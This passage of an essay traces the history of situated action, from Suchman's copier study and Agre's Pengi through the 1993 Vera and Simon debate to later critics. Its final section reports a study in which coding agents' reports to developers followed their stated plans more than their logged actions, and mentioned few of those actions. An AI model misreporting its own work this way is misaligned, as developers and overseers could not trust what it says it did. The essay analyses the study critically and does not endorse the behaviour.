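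AI may also have influenced Suchman. Stan Rosenschein, whom she thanked in 1985 for conversations on "situated automata", worked at SRI, the institute that had built Shakey. He and Leslie Kaelbling controlled robots with digital circuits and analyzed what information each part of a circuit carried. For example, if a wire is on only when there is a wall ahead, an observer can say that the robot knows about the wall, although it stores no statement saying so. The programmer specified goals in a formal language, and software turned them into a circuit before the robot started moving. Their robot Flakey ran in SRI's ordinary offices, near Shakey's old rooms. Agre objected that sensors are too noisy to provide knowledge in this strict sense, and Rosenschein was trying to address this by adding probabilities.

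"Situated" here refers to the connection between a circuit and its surroundings, and has little to do with ethnomethodology. Suchman described the conversations as another way to see how AI researchers thought about action, and her bibliography lists nothing by Rosenschein, Agre, Chapman or Brooks. The acknowledgement shows that she and Rosenschein talked, but not that she took her idea from him.

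### Agre's verdict on Pengi

By 1997 Agre had moved from AI into social science and had concluded that Pengi "did not provide the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped". Pengi had no body and had a view of the whole board from above, so anything on the screen might matter at any moment. It also could not rely on things staying where they were, as people do at home. To keep track of a bee, Pengi had to follow it across the screen with a marker, which Agre came to see as uncomfortably close to giving the bee a name.

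Agre was wary of Pengi's popularity. Many researchers cited the 1987 paper, and he thought this was partly because American military planners had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots. AI researchers and their military funders soon agreed on the need for "reactive planning", a phrase that he and Chapman had called a contradiction in terms. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, introducing Suchman in *The New Media Reader*, considered Agre and Chapman's work compatible with her criticism, but thought that others in AI had applied the new language to the techniques she had argued against.

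Agre put much of the blame on the way AI researchers talked. They used "planning" to mean both a particular set of algorithms and any orderly behavior, so denying the first sounded like denying the second. They told critics to build something better, then described whatever the critics built in the old terms. In the same spirit, Vera and Simon argued in *Situated Action* (1993) that Pengi and Brooks's robots were symbol systems. Agre thought his colleagues were partly right to use the old terms. He and Winograd had each argued in print that the other's technical ideas were less new than they sounded, and Agre decided that both were right.

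Agre's remedy was a *critical technical practice*, in which researchers keep building systems but treat the difficulties they meet as clues to mistaken assumptions. In *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), he described its aim as shifting AI's focus from cognition, meaning abstract processes in the head, to activity in the world. The proposal found an audience in HCI, where Mateas, in *Reflective HCI Workshop* (2003), drew attention to a workshop on it at the field's 2004 conference. Masis, in *Making AI Philosophical Again* (2025), presents it as the center of Agre's legacy. On this reading, AI is a mathematized form of philosophy as well as a branch of engineering, and its metaphors come from a particular history.

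### What "situated" leaves out

Brooks called a robot situated if it dealt with its immediate surroundings rather than an abstract description of them, and embodied if it experienced the world through a body. By his definitions, an airline reservation system is situated, because it handles a stream of requests and its responses vary as its database changes, but it is not embodied. The photocopier at PARC would also count as situated, since its displays depended on its sensors, although this did not help the woman who was holding page two.

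Suchman had used "situated" more broadly. At the end of her thesis, she wrote that the environment in which people act is "the world under interpretation", by which she meant the social world as well as the material one. In the 2007 edition, she turned to Brooks's program and two later MIT robots, Cog, which had a humanoid upper body, and Kismet, a head with movable features. She asked what "situated" leaves out when it means only that a body is in a physical setting. Going by her thesis, the answer would include the work people do together to make sense of each other's actions and repair misunderstandings. She also wrote that the problems she had identified in 1987 persisted despite the turn to "so-called situated computing", and that the developments most relevant to her argument had come less from AI than from digital media and the social study of technology.

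Suchman's objection has little force against Genghis, because a robot can climb over a rock without agreeing with anyone about what the rock means. Agre reported that Brooks wanted to understand how very simple devices interact with the physical world, not to reproduce human activity. Brooks could add that earlier AI researchers had put off dealing with the physical world, and that somebody had to start there. Cog and Kismet are more exposed to the criticism, since a robot's face encourages people to respond to it as they would to a person.

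Some AI researchers also found the usual idea of an environment too narrow. In *Lifeworld Analysis* (1997), Agre and Ian Horswill, a member of Brooks's group, proposed that a description of an agent's environment should include the conventions that agents maintain during their activities. They offered formal tools for describing how these conventions simplify the activities. One of Agre's own habits suggests what they meant. He kept his tea cup on a coaster a little to his left, so he rarely had to look for it. Including conventions brings the environment closer to Suchman's social world, but a convention that a designer has written down in advance still differs from an understanding that two people reach and correct as they go along.

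## Disputes over what situated action shows

In 1993 the journal *Cognitive Science* published a long attack on situated action, together with replies from some of the people it criticized. Alonso Vera was a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Herbert Simon had formulated the planning model with Newell. Vera and Simon thanked Suchman and Agre for comments on their drafts, and Newell for conversations that had sharpened their ideas. (If Duguid is right about the copier tape, Newell had some experience of the problem.)

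Vera and Simon acknowledged that situated action had no official statement of its principles. They applied the term to the work of Suchman, Winograd and Flores, the education researchers Jean Lave and Jim Greeno, Brooks, and Agre and Chapman. They drew six claims from this work, cautioning that nobody need hold all of them. The most important were that situated action requires no internal representations, no internal plans and no symbols. These claims fit Brooks better than Suchman, whose argument was about how plans relate to what people do.

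### What counts as a symbol

Simon and Newell had long held that a *physical symbol system*, a machine that stores and transforms symbols, is necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Vera and Simon defined a symbol as a pattern that designates something, such as an object, a movement or another symbol. The system must be able to compare two patterns and behave differently depending on whether they match. The patterns can be made of any material. They need not be words, and the person who has them need not be aware of them. Vera and Simon even counted the information in DNA as symbolic.

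Winograd and Flores had used driving to show that skilled people act without thinking about their tools. Vera and Simon replied with the example of a driver approaching a bend. In their account, signals from the eyes go through an elaborate process of encoding, which produces a symbol for a road curving to the left. A rule connects this symbol to another for turning left, which sets off the movements of the arms. The driver notices hardly any of this. They argued that the response merely feels direct, because the encoding has already reduced a complicated scene to something simple.

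They also showed that an ordinary symbolic program could work without a plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves it by keeping a list of goals in memory without checking the pegs, so it would fail if somebody moved a disk while it was working. A second program looks for the largest disk that is not yet in place and moves it if it can. Otherwise it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move it to the spare peg. This program works out each move from the current positions of the disks, so it can stop halfway or cope with somebody else moving them.

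The second program was plainly symbolic, yet it met every criterion for situated action that Vera and Simon could find. They added that human beginners often use a strategy like the second program's and shift toward the first program's as they improve, which is hard to reconcile with the view that skill consists of abandoning plans.

Vera and Simon argued that Pengi's phrases were symbols of the same kind as "the largest disk not on the goal peg". Agre and Chapman thought the-bee-that-is-chasing-me differed from a traditional symbol because it could pick out one bee now and another later. Vera and Simon pointed out that "she" and "that bee" also change their reference, and nobody calls them nonsymbolic. They also argued that Pengi's markers had to be part of its internal representation, since nobody had physically marked the bees. They called Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox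 symbol systems"; the robots turned sonar readings into numbers, combined the numbers into a repulsive force, and turned away from it.

They doubted that either design would extend to harder tasks. Navlab, a driverless vehicle developed at Carnegie Mellon, used a neural network to follow a road, but it also needed a map and a planner to determine when to turn left to reach a destination.

### Vending machines, cats and people

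The AI researcher William Clancey gave the most detailed reply in *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation* (1993). He objected that if Brooks's robots were orthodox symbol systems, the term would cover "vending machines, conventional expert systems, situated automata", cats and people. "What then does 'symbol system' explain?" he asked. The label does not help a designer who wants to build a better robot and needs to know how Pengi differs from a program that searches for a plan.

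This objection seriously weakens Vera and Simon's argument. Their full definition includes a memory that stores and modifies structures of symbols. Pengi's logic gates have no memory of their own, and its markers keep track of only a few places on the screen. To count Pengi as a symbol system, Vera and Simon had to rely mostly on the part of the definition about patterns that stand for things. But the looser the definition, the harder it is to believe that being a symbol system is sufficient for intelligence. They could defend the broad definition as a correct classification, but then it would no longer count against Suchman, who could accept that people are symbol systems in this sense and still deny that plans determine what they do.

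Clancey also accused Vera and Simon of a category error. A recipe or a diagram is a symbol for the person who reads it. DNA is a code to the biologist who studies it, but the animal carrying it does not read it. In his view, Vera and Simon had confused these two cases by mistaking descriptions that scientists find useful for things that the brain itself stores and consults. Clancey accepted that symbolic models could describe human behavior and control useful robots, but he denied that a successful model must work the way a person does.

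Clancey theorized that groups of neurons organize themselves during an activity, coordinating perception and movement without first translating the world into descriptions. Suchman had not offered a theory of the brain, and Clancey acknowledged that she might find his version of her ideas uninteresting or incomprehensible.

Suchman (1993) replied in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*, maintaining her view of plans as resources for action. Agre (1993) also replied, in *The Symbolic Worldview*.

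### Running the rapids

In her book, Suchman wrote that someone about to canoe through rapids may plan a course down the river, but when it comes to handling the currents, "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on your skills. Vera and Simon thought this example absurd. They answered that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to set out, and noted that stuntmen often say 99 percent of a stunt is in the planning. A good plan for the rapids, they argued, includes a rough route and strategies for getting back to it after a mistake.

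Suchman's word "abandon" was a bad choice and invited Vera and Simon's reply. They conceded in a footnote that, on the same page, she had allowed that the plan might settle where the canoeist starts from. But they were also defending a looser kind of plan than the one she had attacked. The abstract of her thesis describes a view on which plans "prescribe action at whatever level of detail one might imagine", while Vera and Simon's plans are strategies that make each step depend on what the canoeist finds. Neither side thought that a person could get down a river by carrying out a fixed list of strokes.

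The two sides also used "situated action" for different things. Vera and Simon meant a type of behavior, quick responses based on thin representations, and they praised good plans for reducing the number of emergencies that call for it. Suchman meant something true of all action, including the careful following of a plan. If she is right, the canoeist who keeps perfectly to the chosen route is engaged in situated action throughout. No count of how often people stick to their plans could refute this, which protects her general claim but also makes it hard to test.

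Suchman still disagreed substantively with Vera and Simon about what gets the canoeist from the rough route to the next stroke. Vera and Simon thought that the canoeist's memory contains symbolic rules linking conditions to actions. Suchman thought that anyone following a plan still has to work out how its words fit the circumstances, and that adding rules only adds more words to fit. The programs Vera and Simon described show that rules can produce flexible behavior in the settings they were written for, but not that people have such rules.

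The two sides also disagreed about the social world. Vera and Simon agreed that nearly everything in memory comes from other people, but they thought that for many purposes a simulation could simply be given the relevant knowledge, regardless of its source. Their example was a program that reproduced several months of the biochemist Hans Krebs's experiments. It treated discovery as the work of a single scientist, although Krebs had worked with a doctoral student. Suchman's copier study examined two parties who misunderstood each other although each had reasonable knowledge. A model of one party, however much knowledge it contains, leaves out how they would discover the misunderstanding together.

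Vera and Simon were closer to Suchman on the copier than the tone of the debate suggests. They thought that no complex machine could be transparent to people on first use, since people have to learn every other kind of effective interaction too. Suchman likewise thought that users would always have to make sense of an unfamiliar machine for themselves.

Donald Norman, quoted in LibreTexts' *Symbols and Situations*, said of the dispute that supporters of a new approach stress the flaws of the old one, while defenders of the old approach discount the novelty of the new. In *Situated cognition*, the philosopher Peter Slezak judged that Vera and Simon had rebutted many of the situated claims but had missed a reading that might contain a revolutionary insight. He traced the debate to puzzles familiar from the history of philosophy and psychology.

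### Goals that outlast the situation

The anthropologist Bonnie Nardi raised a different objection in 1996. According to Randall, Marr and Rouncefield, in *Ethnography, Ethnomethodology and Interaction Analysis*, she argued that studies of situated action had no way to deal with goals and motives, because an observer cannot see them directly. She called the approach "slightly behaviouristic". She thought researchers who used it distrusted interviews and treated plans as stories that people tell afterward. They also had trouble accounting for things that persist from one situation to the next, such as institutions and cultural values. If people have routines, something must carry them over from one day to the next, and Nardi thought this left room for the mental representations that these researchers had tried to avoid.

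Randall and colleagues accepted part of this, agreeing that ethnomethodologists refuse to use "goals" and "memory" as cognitive scientists do, to name parts of a mechanism in the head that causes behavior. But ethnomethodologists do not object to the everyday use of such words. Randall and colleagues wrote that no ethnomethodologist would answer a remark about someone's plans by saying that human beings do not plan. On their reading, Suchman claimed only that some forms of cognitive science could not fully account for human behavior. They admitted that she was less clear about plans in other senses, such as plans as artifacts.

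They blamed Nardi's reading partly on Interaction Analysis, a method that uses video to study what people do with each other and with objects. Its practitioners are strict about basing claims on what the recording shows. Randall and colleagues thought this worked for small groups in one room and less well elsewhere. They took as typical a study of software developers and accountants who met over a delayed video link from opposite sides of the United States, which analyzed short sequences of talk very closely. To understand what skill or knowledge meant in those jobs, a researcher would need more ordinary ethnography, with interviews. (The method's proponents said they did interview people, though Randall and colleagues found it unclear what the interviews were for.)

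Their answer therefore defends the theory better than it defends the research practice. Nardi's objection applies fairly directly to the copier study, because Suchman had chosen the tasks herself. The users were making the copies she had asked for, so the tapes could not show why anyone would want five two-sided copies or what would happen at work if they failed to get them. The objection applies less to the Underground control room, where Heath and Luff found that staff relied on their knowledge of the timetable and of earlier problems that day.

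### Suchman answers her readers

In 2003 the *Journal of the Learning Sciences* held a symposium on the book, to which Vera contributed, and Suchman replied to her commentators. She returned to the discussion in "Readings and Responses", a new opening chapter for the 2007 edition. Duguid notes that the original text is almost unchanged in that edition, with new chapters before and after it and new footnotes commenting on it. Suchman maintained that she wanted to know how people put their plans into practice, and had not offered situated action as a replacement for planning.

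Duguid thought it had been convenient for AI to read Suchman as denying that people use plans. People obviously do use them, so a theorist who read her this way could dismiss her and carry on as before. His criticism fits the abstract of Vera and Simon's paper, where they attribute to supporters of situated action the claim that planning is irrelevant to everyday activity. It is less fair to the paper itself, where they quote Suchman as saying that plans play a role before and after action, and dispute how small a role she gives them during it.

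Duguid's account of Xerox copier repair technicians, whom his colleague Julian Orr had studied, illustrates Suchman's point better than the canoe does. The technicians appeared to follow their instructions because the company expected it, but they had to improvise because the instructions did not cover many of the faults they met. Appearing to follow the instructions was part of the work, and it hid how inadequate the instructions were and whatever the technicians had learned by departing from them.

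Duguid had some reservations when he reread the book. He thought it had too little theory and owed more to Heidegger than Suchman acknowledged. He also found it somewhat ironic that she tried to correct her readers, since an author can't control what people do with a book any more than a designer can control what they do with a machine.

Some admirers misread the book too. Rooksby (2013) pointed out in *Wild in the laboratory* that HCI researchers often discuss it in connection with ethnographic fieldwork, and that some cite it as though it were a field study. But its examples come from a laboratory, and it contains criticisms of ethnography. The mistake is understandable, because Suchman is an anthropologist who did watch people in offices before she filmed anyone, and others took her book as a reason to leave the laboratory. Rooksby concluded instead that researchers should give up methods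 that ignore how people actually do things, which they can study inside or outside a laboratory.

### Agents that write their plans down

Recent work on language models regularly mentions Suchman, but not all of it uses her analysis. Davis (2026), in *Interaction-Centered Intelligence*, gives her a paragraph as a forerunner of the view that intelligence arises in interaction, then develops a theory of human-AI creativity from other sources. Rost (2026), in *Co-Disclosing the Computer*, takes more from her. He imagines a computer without fixed applications, on which a language model builds tools as they are needed. In one example, someone sketches a garden and a slider for the seasons appears beside the drawing. Rost draws on Suchman and conversation analysis for the idea that such a system should interpret each action in light of what the user has just done, and should offer ways to repair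 misunderstandings as a normal part of use. He invented the examples and did not test them on users.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) apply Suchman's argument to data in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. They analyzed 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit and run software. An agent often states a plan, acts, and then writes a report for the developer, while a separate log records each action. The researchers sorted the steps in the plan, log and report into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and compared the sequences. If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but only reads and edits, they score the divergence as one third because one of the three planned steps is missing from the log.

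On average, the agents abandoned 27.7 percent of their planned steps. Departing from the plan did not make the developer more likely to change the agent's code later. The reports referred to only about one action in eleven. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to follow the log, but the further the agent departed, the more its report resembled the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich connected this with Suchman's claim that people use plans afterward to account for what they did.

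That last result follows partly from how their index is calculated. The index subtracts the report's match with the log from its match with the plan. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, whatever matches the plan also matches the log, so the index cannot rise above zero. There is more room for a positive score as the log diverges further from the plan. This makes the overall correlation less impressive than it looks, though it does not explain why the scores turned positive in the most divergent sessions. The measure is also coarse, since the typical report contained only four claims.

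The abandoned steps cannot settle the 1993 argument either. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich present the symbolic side as holding that plans control action and that deviations are exceptions. But Vera and Simon had said that most plans are strategies people adjust as they go, so an agent that drops a quarter of its steps fits their view about as well as it fits Suchman's.

Agents like these are not evidence about people. Pengi had already shown that behavior can look planned without a plan behind it, and behavior that looks improvised may likewise not be. Orr's technicians kept up the appearance of following instructions because their employer expected it, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say that their data cannot explain why the agents' reports lean toward the plan, and they limit their claims to software.

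An agent's ability to revise its plans has little bearing on Suchman's claim about what a machine can register. An agent that changes course after a failed test has the test result, which may contain little information about what the developer wanted. The bigger change since the copier is that people can now ask the machine questions in words. When the woman holding page two asked whether it had made four copies of the first page, a system that could process her question might have told her what had gone wrong, but it would still have had to recognize that she misunderstood the job. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (Vishwarupe, Jirotka and Shadbolt, 2026), based on interviews with 16 designers, developers and other practitioners, found that in many settings users still have to diagnose the misunderstanding, supply the missing assumptions and try again.
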